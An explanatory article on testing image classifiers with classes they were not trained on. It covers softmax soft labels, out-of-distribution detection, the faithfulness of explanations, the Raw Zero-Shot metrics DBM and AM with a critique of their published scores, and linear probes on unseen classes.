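# Testing image classifiers and their explanations on classes they were not trained on

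## What a classifier does with an object it has no label for

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "bear" or "zebra". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable settings. A training algorithm tunes those settings on labelled pictures until the outputs mostly match the labels. Developers then usually test the network on new pictures from the same categories.

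Some researchers test classifiers on pictures of objects that match none of the labels, to find out what a network has learned and to check methods for explaining its decisions. A category is an *unseen class* for a network if the training set had no labelled examples of it and the network has no output for it. *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki, 2019) illustrates the idea with a giant panda and a network whose only labels are bear, zebra and bird.

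### From pixels to soft labels

The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. The first layer computes weighted sums of those numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The results are the layer's activations. Each later layer does the same to the activations of the layer before it. Researchers call these internal activations the network's *representation* of the picture, and the network computes its output from them.

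The last layer turns the representation into one raw score per label. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. For the panda network, the probability of "bear" is

exp(bear score) ÷ [exp(bear score) + exp(zebra score) + exp(bird score)]

and the other two labels follow the same pattern. These probabilities are the classifier's *soft labels* for the picture. Exponentials are always positive and the division makes the results sum to one, so every picture ends up shared out among the labels that exist.

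Suppose the panda photograph produces raw scores of 8.0 for bear, 7.57 for zebra and 3.91 for bird. Softmax turns these into about 60%, 39% and 1%. The scores are invented to reproduce the split in a thought experiment by Kotyan and colleagues, in which the panda shares its body shape with the bear and its colouring with the zebra. A soft label of 39% may not mean "39% of the zebra's features", because softmax uses exponentials, which exaggerate the gaps between scores. If the zebra score fell to 5.0, the bear share would rise to about 94%, though the network would still be responding to the panda's colouring to some degree.

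The network cannot answer "none of these" for the panda. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) traced this to softmax, which assumes a closed set of labels. In the paper's examples, a network trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs, commonly used with 1,000 categories) labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" and an unfamiliar fish "hammerhead shark". Kyushu University's *Breaking AIs to make them better* (2022), a press release about later work by the panda group, reports that all the networks in the study produced an answer for unfamiliar images, which the arithmetic guarantees.

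Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unfamiliar inputs get a low probability for every label, so a simple threshold would catch few of them. They proposed replacing softmax with a layer that also estimates the probability of "unknown". Nine years later, *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) still described conventional networks as confidently placing unknown classes among the known ones.

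The soft labels still help to tell unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten everyday categories, and tested it on pictures from six other datasets. They used the highest soft label as a measure of familiarity and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The AUROC averaged 93.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A network with a high AUROC can still be overconfident, because AUROC measures only ranking. For example, an unfamiliar picture with a top soft label of 90% ranks below familiar pictures at 99%.

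Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores. Subtracting 5 from each of the panda's raw scores gives 3.0, 2.57 and −1.09 but leaves the soft labels unchanged. A panda that scored high on both "bear" and "zebra" could therefore have the same soft labels as one that scored low on everything. Wang and colleagues observed that unfamiliar pictures tend to produce smaller activations overall just before the final layer. When they used the highest raw score instead of the highest soft label, the average AUROC rose from 93.4% to 94.4%. The gain was small, so in this setting softmax had kept most of the information useful for detecting unfamiliar pictures.

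The raw scores also matter because they reflect resemblance between classes. Bendale and Boult found that pictures of hammerhead sharks raised the scores for great white sharks, whales and large fish as well, but not those for dogs and baseballs. If a network responds to shared visual properties in this way, how it splits its scores for a panda between bear and zebra could reveal something about the properties it has learned.

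### Unseen classes and other unfamiliar inputs

Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, give a more exact definition, in which one distribution is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the other has almost none. Their example is a picture of a car given to an animal classifier.

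A picture can be unfamiliar in two ways. The object may belong to a new category, which the literature calls semantic shift, or it may belong to a known category but look different from the training pictures, which is called covariate shift. A blurred photo of a dog and a painting of a dog are examples of covariate shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists datasets that produce this kind of shift by changing an image's style, swapping its background or corrupting it.

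Researchers can measure a network's accuracy on images of blurred dogs because the network has a correct label for them. If it has no panda label, it can't classify a panda correctly, so researchers can only judge whether its soft labels are sensible, which requires someone to define "sensible".

People who study robustness call the blurred dog OOD, but people who build detectors for unknown objects generally count it as in-distribution because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the second convention and writes the two shifts in symbols, with X for the image and Y for the label. Covariate shift changes P(X), and semantic shift changes P(Y) by adding classes that were not in the training data. The two overlap, because new classes bring new images and so change P(X) as well. Below, "OOD" covers both kinds of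 input, and "unseen class" refers only to new categories.

Unseen classes also differ in how far they lie from the known ones. For a network trained on dog breeds, a new breed is near, while a microscope slide is far. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other specific objects, such as bottles and apples, as near. They count handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far, because these differ from the training pictures in low-level statistics as well as in meaning.

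That rule did not work for ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories are so varied that the team could not tell from meaning alone which new categories were near. Instead, they grouped the test datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. This is practical but somewhat circular, since "near" then partly means "hard to detect". *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) notes that more recent studies treat semantic shift as a matter of degree, which seems the better approach.

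How similar the new categories are to the training categories appears to affect the results. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on some categories of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested it on the rest, the highest soft label reached an AUROC of only 79.8%. The average was 93.4% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on outside datasets. The comparison is rough because the Tiny ImageNet network was also less accurate on its own categories (83.4% against 95.5%), so similarity cannot explain the whole gap.

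A dataset with different label names may still contain objects from the classes a classifier was trained on. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlapped with CIFAR's categories. A researcher who skips this step may unknowingly study how the classifier recognises familiar objects.

The panda is fairly similar to the classes the three-label network was trained on. It has fur, four legs and a face, and the network probably learned something about each of these in training. A microscope slide has much less in common with the training images. Softmax still divides the probability among bear, zebra and bird, but the division may reflect little more than a chance match of colour or texture.

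### What people use to explain a classifier

Soft labels give the network's answer without the reasons for it. Researchers have developed several families of interpretability method to recover the reasons.

An *attribution map* is a heat map that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a chosen output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a neutral baseline such as a black image. Because someone has to choose the output first, a picture of a panda can have one map for "bear" and another for "zebra". No map can show why the picture is a panda, because the classifier has no panda output.

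The word "prototype" refers to two different things. A *synthesised prototype* is an image that an optimisation procedure generates to show what a network associates with a class. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) presents a method that needs only the network, without any photographs. A *learned prototype* is part of the classifier, which stores examples or image parts during training and classifies a new picture by comparing it with them. *The Need for Empirical Evaluation of Explanation Quality* describes the version in which each prototype is a list of numbers that represents a typical observation.

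The remaining families work on the activations inside the network. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a frozen network's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether the animal has stripes. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate model that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary of features. Researchers then try to work out what each entry stands for, often by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

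### What the panda can be used to find out

Pictures of unseen classes can help with three questions about a network and its explanations.

One way to judge a classifier's representation is to look at how it labels objects from classes it was not trained on. Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas (2022), in *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences*, start from the principle that a network with rich features should represent an unseen class as a combination of classes it has learned. They test this by leaving a class out of training and recording the soft labels the network gives to images of that class.

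Another question is how *faithful* an explanation is, meaning how closely it matches what the network computes. A method may give faithful explanations for ordinary pictures of bears but not for pictures of pandas.

A network may also rely on a *spurious feature*, a property that goes with a class in the training data without being part of the object. If nearly every zebra in the training set stood on dry grass, the network may have learned to use grass as evidence for "zebra". Ordinary test pictures don't reveal this, because the zebras in them also stand on grass. A picture of a panda on dry grass could reveal it, because part of the network's score for "zebra" would come from the grass.

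A researcher who uses a heat map to learn that the network relies on grass must already trust the heat map, but to check whether the heat map is trustworthy, the researcher would like to know beforehand whether the network relies on grass.

### The identification problem

Judging an explanation by whether it makes sense measures its *plausibility*, which is how sensible it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language software, warns against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Its example is a system with an extra component that writes out reasons for each decision, which developers train on reasons that people have written. The output will sound convincing, but nothing ties it to how the system reached the decision. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case,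 since people will act on it.

Checking faithfulness directly would require a *ground-truth explanation*, an independently known account of what the network used. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) described this as an open question for deep networks and advised researchers not to claim faithfulness until it was settled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that researchers still rely on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

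In the panda example, a network with a good representation might base its "zebra" score on the panda's black-and-white fur, while a network with a poor one might base it on the grass. An unfaithful attribution map for "zebra" could then highlight whichever of the two the network did not use.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Good representation** | The network uses the fur and the map highlights the fur | The network uses the fur and the map highlights the grass |
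| **Poor representation** | The network uses the grass and the map highlights the grass | The network uses the grass and the map highlights the fur |

The researcher sees only the explanation map. If it highlights the grass, the network may really be relying on the grass, or the explanation method may be misrepresenting a network that works properly. If it highlights the fur, the network and the method may both be working, or a flaw in the method may be hiding a flaw in the network. The map that highlights the fur is more dangerous because it looks sensible, so nobody is likely to investigate it.

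For example, a researcher might think there is a 30% chance that the network uses the grass, and an 80% chance that the map is faithful, whatever the network uses. A map that highlights the grass then raises the first chance to 63%. If the researcher thinks the map is only 60% likely to be faithful, the same map raises it only to 39%. The conclusion about the network therefore depends heavily on the method's assumed reliability, and there is no good way to estimate that without ground truth.

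Sundararajan and colleagues met this difficulty with ordinary pictures. They considered deleting the pixels with the highest attribution and measuring how far the score drops, but the altered picture may look like nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. They also considered checking whether the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But a network may also use context, as when the map for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf. They concluded that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish errors by the model from errors by the attribution method, or either of these from side effects of altering the picture. They turned to axioms instead, such as the requirement that if two inputs differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive some attribution. Axioms can rule out some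 bad methods, but they cannot confirm that the map for a particular picture is right.

It is harder to tell whether a network has picked up on something relevant when it was not trained on the class in the image. If it correctly labels a photograph of a zebra, that is at least weak evidence that it has. Accuracy can't provide this evidence for the panda, because the network has no panda label and every answer it can give is wrong.

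A strange map may still be correct. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a network deliberately trained on pictures whose backgrounds gave away the label, so the researchers had good reason to expect it to rely on the background. The attribution methods they tested did highlight the background, so the maps looked odd but were apparently right. Even so, people who saw the maps in a user study were unsure whether the model was reliable and did not reject it outright.

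Jessica Rumbelow, a co-author of *Prototype Generation*, made the general point when discussing her method for sorting a language model's activations into regions. A reader had asked whether each region captures one whole concept, and she replied that interpretability research has no ground truth for models of any reasonable size. She said a model might represent a single concept in scattered, odd-looking pieces, and "results that accurately capture that would be seen as a method failure". She added that it is also easy to make the opposite mistake of favouring methods whose results look sensible but miss whatever odd thing the model is doing.

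Her argument also applies to image classifiers, with little change. A network might have no single feature for black-and-white animals, only one for stripes on a pale background and another for dark patches around eyes. A method that correctly found both features would look messier than one that wrongly reported a single "black-and-white animal" feature.

Rumbelow thinks good tests are typically causal, meaning that they change something inside the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. She describes her own small experiments of this kind as interesting but not conclusive. For the panda, the simplest version would be to replace the grass with snow and see whether the zebra share falls. This is a better test than asking whether the map looks right, but the zebra share could also fall because a panda pasted onto snow is another picture unlike the training data.

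## Leaving one class out of training and measuring the response to it

The panda example comes from a test that Kotyan and colleagues call Raw Zero-Shot. In ordinary zero-shot learning, researchers give a classifier extra information to help it recognise categories it has no training pictures of, such as a list of attributes showing that zebras have stripes and bears do not. In Raw Zero-Shot, they leave out this information and look only at the soft labels.

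The researchers remove every picture of one class from a dataset of N classes and train a network on the other N − 1. They then show the network only pictures of the removed class and record the soft labels for each picture. They repeat this for every class, each time putting the previous class back and training a new network. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the test requires ten networks for each network design.

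The removed pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so the main difference is their category. With pictures from another dataset, the network might have responded to differences in lighting, cropping or image quality instead. Removing each class in turn also keeps the results from depending on one conveniently chosen class.

Kotyan and colleagues call the soft labels for a removed class its "Amalgam Proportion", because they treat the labels as a description of the new class as a mixture of known ones. Nobody knows the correct mixture for a class such as pandas, so the group devised two metrics that don't require it.

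### Whether pictures of one class get similar soft labels

The Davies–Bouldin Metric, or DBM, rests on the hypothesis that a network with general features should respond to all pandas in much the same way. If it associates pandas with a bear's shape and a zebra's colouring, it should do so for every panda picture, and the soft labels should form a tight cluster. The metric is

DBM = √[ (|z₁ − G|² + |z₂ − G|² + … + |zₙ − G|²) ÷ n ]

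where n is the number of pictures, z₁ is the list of soft labels for the first picture, and G is the average of all n lists. The bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. DBM is therefore a typical distance between one picture's soft labels and the average, and a lower score counts as better.

The table works this out for three imaginary networks, each of which receives four panda pictures and has the labels bear, zebra and bird.

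| Soft labels for the four pictures (bear, zebra, bird) | Average | DBM |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.10 |
| (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.79 |
| (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

In the top row, two pictures lie on the average and the other two have a squared distance of 0.02 from it. The mean squared distance is 0.01, and the DBM is its square root, 0.10. In the middle row, the squared distance is 0.375 for each "bear" and 0.875 for both the "zebra" and the "bird", so the mean is 0.625 and the DBM is 0.79.

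The network in the bottom row gets the best possible score by labelling every panda a bear with complete certainty, though it may have learned nothing about colouring. In the July 2020 revision of their preprint, Kotyan and colleagues point out that a dense cluster does not necessarily mean the new class has merged with a single known class, but DBM gives its best score when the two have merged.

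The metric is named after an index that Davies and Bouldin published in 1979 in *A Cluster Separation Measure*. The original index compares the spread of clusters with the distance between their centres, so it gives better scores to clusters that are tight and far apart. DBM measures only the spread. If it also measured separation, the network in the bottom row would do badly, because its panda cluster would lie on top of its bear cluster.

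DBM also depends on how confident a network is. If a change in training moves every list of soft labels 10% of the way towards an even split, DBM falls by 10%, even though the order of the labels stays the same for every picture. A less confident network can therefore get a better score than a more confident one with the same features.

The hypothesis is also open to question. A close-up of a panda's face and a distant panda halfway up a tree share few visible features, so a network that responded accurately to what each picture contains might give them different mixtures. In the 2020 revision, Kotyan and colleagues plotted the soft labels in two dimensions and found that the deeper networks often split a removed class into separate groups. They took this as a sign of a poorer representation because they expected one mixture per class, but it could also mean that the class contains several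 kinds of picture.

### Whether a network trained on the class gives the same mixture

For the Amalgam Metric, or AM, the group needed a reference mixture. They got it from a "standard" network of the same design, trained on all N classes. Suppose the standard network receives a panda picture and gives 90% to "panda", 6% to "bear", 3% to "zebra" and 1% to "bird". The researchers discard the panda share and rescale the rest to sum to one, which gives 60%, 30% and 10%. They then compare this with the mixture from the network trained without pandas:

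AM = (|H′₁ − H₁| + |H′₂ − H₂| + … ) ÷ (N − 1)

H₁ is the probability that the network trained without pandas gives to the first known label, added up over all the panda pictures. H′₁ is the same total for the rescaled reference. The sum runs over all N − 1 known labels.

If the network trained without pandas has an average output of (0.6, 0.4, 0) over four pictures, its totals are 2.4, 1.6 and 0. A reference of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for each picture has totals of 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4. The absolute differences add up to 0.8, and dividing by three labels gives an AM of about 0.27.

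AM rests on the hypothesis that classes share features, so a network should be able to describe pandas about as well without having trained on them. Kotyan and colleagues interpret a low AM as a preference for general features that many classes share, and a high AM as a sign that the standard network learned special features from the panda pictures, which changed its mixture. Their 2020 revision called the reference the "ground truth" and a low AM a better prediction of it, and they seem wise to have claimed less in the later wording.

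Because AM uses totals instead of averages, it grows with the number of pictures. With 400 panda pictures and the same average mixtures, the AM in the example would be 27 instead of 0.27. Scores from datasets of different sizes must therefore be divided by the number of pictures before they can be compared. Totals can also hide disagreement about individual pictures. The scattered network in the middle row of the table has totals of 2, 1 and 1. A reference that gave every picture (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) would have the same totals, so AM would be zero even though the scattered network assigns each picture entirely to one class and the reference splits each picture among three.

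A more basic weakness is that the reference may be mostly noise. Training pushes the standard network to give all its probability to "panda", so the shares left for the other labels can be tiny. If the network gives 99.9% to "panda", rescaling magnifies the remaining 0.1% a thousandfold, whether its split among the other labels reflects real resemblance or is mostly noise. The test also uses a removed class's training pictures as well as its test pictures, so for CIFAR-10 the standard network had already trained on 5,000 of the 6,000 pictures used to compute the reference.

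A flaw shared by two networks would not show up in AM either, because AM measures whether the networks agree. If both associate pandas with zebras because of the grass in the background, their mixtures will agree and AM will be low.

Two networks trained on identical data from different random starting points will usually give slightly different soft labels. An AM above zero therefore doesn't by itself confirm special features, although Kotyan and colleagues say it does. Comparing two standard networks would show how much of the AM comes from the random starting points alone, but the published tables don't include such a comparison.

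### What the networks scored

Kotyan and colleagues ran the test on three datasets with ten classes each. Fashion MNIST has 7,000 small grey pictures of clothing per class, and CIFAR-10 has 6,000 pictures per class. They built the third, Sub-ImageNet, by merging 100 ImageNet categories into ten broad classes of about 13,500 pictures each. They made some of these classes similar, such as dogs and felines or fruit and vegetables, because CIFAR-10 also has similar classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks.

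They tested two network designs on Fashion MNIST, two on Sub-ImageNet and eight on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 designs range from LeNet, a small early network, to much deeper ones such as ResNet and DenseNet. Unlike the rest, CapsNet groups its neurons into "capsules" and changes how it routes signals between them from picture to picture.

The table gives the average scores over the ten removed classes of CIFAR-10. The 2020 column comes from the revised preprint and the others from the 2022 publication.

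| Network | DBM | AM in 2020 | AM in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 0.43 | 386 | 97 |
| LeNet | 0.54 | 474 | 116 |
| WideResNet | 0.58 | 660 | 417 |
| DenseNet | 0.61 | 658 | 315 |
| VGG | 0.61 | 646 | 271 |
| Network in Network | 0.63 | 646 | 186 |
| AllConv | 0.64 | 634 | 150 |
| ResNet | 0.64 | 655 | 234 |

CapsNet ranks first and LeNet second on both metrics. Kotyan and colleagues conclude that deeper networks do not necessarily have features that transfer better to new classes. They suggest that CapsNet's routing may explain its lead, and they call for more research on it.

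The worst possible DBM with nine known labels is about 0.94. A score of 0.64 could come from a network that confidently gave about three-quarters of the pictures the same label and spread the rest evenly. So even the networks at the bottom of the table may have been fairly consistent.

The two metrics rank the six networks below LeNet in almost opposite orders. WideResNet has the best DBM of the six and the worst AM, while AllConv has the best AM and is tied for the worst DBM. Kotyan and colleagues describe the metrics as complementary views of the same property, but it is hard to tell from these scores which of the six has the best features. Their DBM scores also span only 0.06, while each network's standard deviation across removed classes is between 0.08 and 0.15.

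CapsNet's lead may partly come from the form of its output. In the original 2017 design, each label's score is the length of a vector, and the scores don't have to sum to one. If Kotyan and colleagues kept that design, CapsNet could give an unfamiliar object a low score for every label. Its outputs would then lie close together regardless of what features it had learned. LeNet may have a smaller advantage of the same kind if it is less confident than the deeper networks.

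The group also applied six defences against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture that an algorithm chooses to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked pictures, gave the clearest results. With it, DBM and AM each fell for seven of the eight CIFAR-10 networks. For ResNet, DBM fell from 0.63 to 0.43 and AM from 234 to 87. This is probably the study's best evidence that a training method can change how networks respond to unseen classes, though part of the fall in DBM could reflect lower confidence.

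Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct label slightly below the usual 100% and splits the remainder equally among the other labels. It had a mixed effect, lowering DBM for seven of the eight networks but raising AM for all eight. Kotyan and colleagues interpret this as tighter clusters combined with more special features.

There may be a simpler explanation. Label smoothing trains the standard network to split its leftover probability evenly, which makes the reference mixture nearly even too. A network not trained on trucks will probably still label most trucks as cars, and its mixture will be far from even. Smoothed targets also discourage confident predictions, which would lower DBM. It is also unclear whether tight clusters are a benefit, since label smoothing can make features less useful for recognising new classes.

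Kotyan and colleagues say that adversarial defences generally improve the transfer of features. Thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel's brightness into a row of on–off values, is a clear exception in their table. It raised AM for all eight networks and DBM for seven.

### Numbers that changed between versions

The CIFAR-10 AM scores fell sharply between the 2020 revision and the 2022 publication, while those for Fashion MNIST and Sub-ImageNet stayed exactly the same. LeNet's CIFAR-10 score fell by about three-quarters, and WideResNet's by little more than a third.

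The 2020 scores suggest that the rescaling step may have been left out. For six of the eight networks in Kotyan and colleagues' revision, AM lies between 634 and 660, just below 667, which is 6,000 pictures divided by nine labels. Without rescaling, the standard network's totals for the nine other labels would be close to zero, because it gives most of its probability to the correct label. The totals for the network trained without that class add up to 6,000, so the difference divided by nine would be just under 667.

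This is an inference from the numbers, but other results fit it. Without rescaling, AM would mostly measure how confident the standard network is about a class it was trained on. A network like LeNet would then score well because it is unsure. Label smoothing would lower AM by reducing confidence, and in the 2020 revision it did lower AM for all eight networks, the reverse of the published result. An appendix to the revision compares AM with how far an attack reduces the network's confidence in the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.91 or higher for 31 of the 40 combinations of network and attack. It was much weaker for a few of the others, and for the Sub-ImageNet networks it ranged from 0.10 to 0.75. The strong correlations would make sense if AM were tracking confidence, since an attack can reduce confidence by more when it starts higher.

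If this is right, the published CIFAR-10 scores include the rescaling, while the unchanged scores for the other two datasets may not. Dividing the scores by the number of pictures gives some support for this. The share of probability that would have to move for the two sets of totals to match is AM × (N − 1) ÷ 2n. This share ranges from 7% to 31% for the published CIFAR-10 networks, but is about 44% for all four networks on the other datasets.

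The paper also reports two different DBM scores for CapsNet without a defence, 0.43 in the table that compares designs and 0.10 in the table that compares defences. The other seven networks' scores differ by at most 0.03 between the two tables. CapsNet scores between 0.15 and 0.23 with the six defences, so all six made it worse if its score without a defence was 0.10 and better if it was 0.43.

The first version of the preprint, *Representation Quality Explains Adversarial Attacks* (Vargas, Kotyan and Matsuki, 2019), gives CapsNet yet another DBM, 0.23. It reports the best AM for AllConv, at 101, followed by CapsNet at 124 and LeNet at 144. CapsNet's DBM varies between versions but is always the lowest, while the AM ranking is less secure.

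### The link with adversarial attacks

The titles of all three versions connect the test to adversarial attacks. To check this connection, Kotyan and colleagues tested whether classes with better scores are harder to attack. For each network, they ran five attacks, measured how much each attack changed the pictures of each class on average, and correlated these amounts with the classes' DBM and AM scores. A larger change generally means that a class was harder to attack, but this measure is less reliable for three of the attacks because the researchers capped how far those attacks could change each pixel.

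All 60 correlations with DBM are negative, as the group expected, meaning that classes with tighter clusters tend to need larger changes. But only 11 have a p-value below 0.05, and five of those are for WideResNet. Each correlation appears to use ten points, one per class, so it has to be below about −0.63 to reach that threshold.

The consistent direction is some evidence, but weaker than 60 independent results would be, because the eight CIFAR-10 networks share the same ten classes and two of the attacks are so similar that their correlations are almost identical. The paper reports a high correlation and a low p-value "in general", which overstates the DBM results.

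AM has stronger correlations, with p-values below 0.05 for 36 of the 60. Fifty-five of the 60 are positive, so classes with a higher AM tend to need larger changes. If a high AM means poorer transfer, as the group proposes, then poorer transfer goes with greater robustness. The AM results are then evidence against the published claim that networks with better transfer are generally more robust, while the DBM results give it some support.

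The confidence explanation may account for this as well. The published AM correlations for CIFAR-10 match those from 2020 to two decimal places, even though the AM scores changed, so the correlations may have been calculated from the old scores. If those scores mostly measured confidence, the correlations would mean that an attack has to change a picture more when the standard network is sure of its class, which is unsurprising and has nothing to do with unseen classes.

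Kotyan and colleagues hypothesise that poor transfer to new classes and weak robustness to adversarial noise share a cause, which they call "dataset bias", a bias towards the classes and kinds of picture in the training set. A network can learn to separate its training classes very well, but the separation only has to hold for pictures like those it was trained on. Pictures of new classes and pictures with adversarial noise both fall outside that range.

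The idea is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. Other causes could produce the same pattern, such as differences in confidence or in how visually distinctive the classes are. A stronger test would vary the bias, for example by training on more or fewer kinds of picture, and check whether transfer and robustness rise and fall together.

The researchers state two limits. Every unseen class came from the same dataset as the known ones, and they removed only one class at a time, leaving the effect of relationships between removed and remaining classes for future work. The second limit could matter a good deal for DBM. A network trained without cars has still seen trucks, and if it confidently labels every car a truck, it gets a good DBM score, close to zero. If the researchers removed both classes, the same network design might spread the cars across ships, planes and other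 labels and score much worse.

### Rangoli patterns and microscope images

More recent work has used classes less like those in the training data. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, on microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art made of geometric and floral patterns. ImageNet has no label for either. For comparison, they also used pictures of cats, dogs and cars, with 100 pictures of each kind.

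Instead of soft labels, they studied the activations just before the final layer, a list of 2,048 numbers for ResNet-50 and 1,280 for MobileNetV2. They averaged these lists over the pictures of a class and rescaled the average to sum to one. They call the result the class's "activation blueprint". Then they rescaled each picture's own list in the same way and measured how far it departed from the blueprint with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

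KL = P₁ × ln(P₁ ÷ Q₁) + P₂ × ln(P₂ ÷ Q₂) + …

P is the picture's rescaled list and Q is the blueprint. A tiny constant added to each Q prevents division by zero. With three activations and a blueprint of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a picture with exactly that pattern has a divergence of 0, while one with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has a divergence of about 0.27. A low average divergence within a class means its pictures produce similar patterns.

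This measure avoids some problems with DBM, since it doesn't depend on softmax or on which labels exist. But it discards the overall strength of the activations, because doubling every activation would leave the rescaled list unchanged. It therefore misses the weaker activations that Wang and colleagues found for unfamiliar pictures.

As one would expect, pictures from the familiar classes were closest to the blueprint of their own class, and the cat blueprint was closer to the dog blueprint than to the car blueprint. In both networks, divergence within a class was much higher for rangoli and microscope images than for cats, dogs or cars. Ponde and colleagues conclude that the networks represent unseen concepts less coherently, but add that this doesn't mean the networks fail to extract useful features from the pictures.

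The labels were scattered too. The most common label covered 22% of the rangoli pictures for ResNet-50 and 14% for MobileNetV2. For microscope images, the figures were 15% and 12%. The five most common labels together covered 37% to 63% of the unfamiliar pictures, compared with 89% to 99% for cats, dogs and cars.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the team merged the detailed labels for familiar pictures into broad groups. ImageNet has separate labels for many dog breeds. If dog pictures were split evenly among 20 breeds, the most common label would cover 5% of them before merging, and "dog" would cover all of them afterwards. Some of the gap is probably real, though, because the breeds are all dogs, while the labels for rangoli and microscope images were mostly unrelated to one another.

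It is less clear that unfamiliarity caused the greater variation in activations. Rangoli designs differ in colour, shape and layout, while cats all have roughly the same body. A class with more varied pictures would probably produce more varied activations even if the network had been trained on that class.

The measure can respond to changes in visual content when the category stays the same. In another experiment, the team built a blueprint from pictures of Indian roads and found that Turkish roads diverged from it more than other Indian roads did. The vegetation, vehicles and road markings differ between the two sets. Sleeping and standing cats, however, had almost the same divergence from a sleeping-cat blueprint.

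The study had no control class that was both familiar to the networks and as varied as rangoli. Quilts and prayer rugs would have been useful, since both have ImageNet labels and come in many patterns and colours. If they had turned out as scattered as rangoli, variety would be the more likely explanation. The study used 100 pictures per class and two image networks, and Ponde and colleagues describe their findings as indicative rather than conclusive.

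Raw Zero-Shot offers a way to separate the two explanations. Researchers could train one network with a rangoli label and another without it, then measure the divergence in each network on the same test pictures. Because the pictures would be equally varied for both, any difference between the networks would have to come from the training. Some difference is almost certain, because training on a label pushes a network to respond similarly to pictures with that label. It would be more useful to measure how much of the spread remained in the network that had the label.

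## Training a new readout to recognise unseen classes

A network may give a set of rangoli patterns many different labels and still compute activations that would separate them from other unfamiliar patterns. The soft labels can't show this, because training fitted the last layer to different classes. To check, researchers can freeze the rest of the network and train a new last layer, called a linear probe, to predict the labels of pictures from unseen classes using the network's activations. They then measure the probe's accuracy on other pictures of the same classes.

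The last layer of a classifier computes its raw scores as

z = Wx + b

where x is the list of activations, W holds one row of weights per label, and b adds a fixed amount to each label's score. Suppose x has three entries, which respond to fur, black-and-white colouring and dark patches around the eyes. A network trained on bears, zebras and birds may give the eye patches a weight of zero for every label. A panda with activations (1, 1, 1) and a skunk with (1, 1, 0) then get identical soft labels. A probe trained on labelled pandas and skunks can put all its weight on the third entry and separate them perfectly.

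A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 activations before its last layer and 1,000 labels, so the activations can vary in at least 1,048 independent ways without changing any raw score. Much of that variation may be useless for recognising unseen classes, but a probe can use any of it that helps.

### How accuracy falls with distance from the training classes

Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, built the ImageNet-CoG benchmark to test whether probes do worse on classes further from the training set. They started with ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories, including the usual 1,000. They removed those 1,000 and every broader category that contains one of them. For example, they removed "cat" because "tiger cat" is a training class. They also removed categories of people, offensive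 or ambiguous categories, those with fewer than 782 pictures, and any that contained another remaining category, which left 5,146 unseen classes.

The team ranked these with WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that linguists built by hand. The measure is called Lin similarity:

similarity(A, B) = 2 × IC(C) ÷ [IC(A) + IC(B)]

C is the narrowest category that contains both A and B. IC stands for information content and equals −log p, where p is the share of the hierarchy's concepts that fall under the category. In a hierarchy of 1,000 concepts, two single concepts each have an IC of 6.9. If their narrowest shared category covers ten concepts, its IC is 4.6 and the similarity is 0.67. If it covers 500, its IC is 0.69 and the similarity is 0.10. An unseen class's similarity to ImageNet is its highest similarity to any of the 1,000 training classes.

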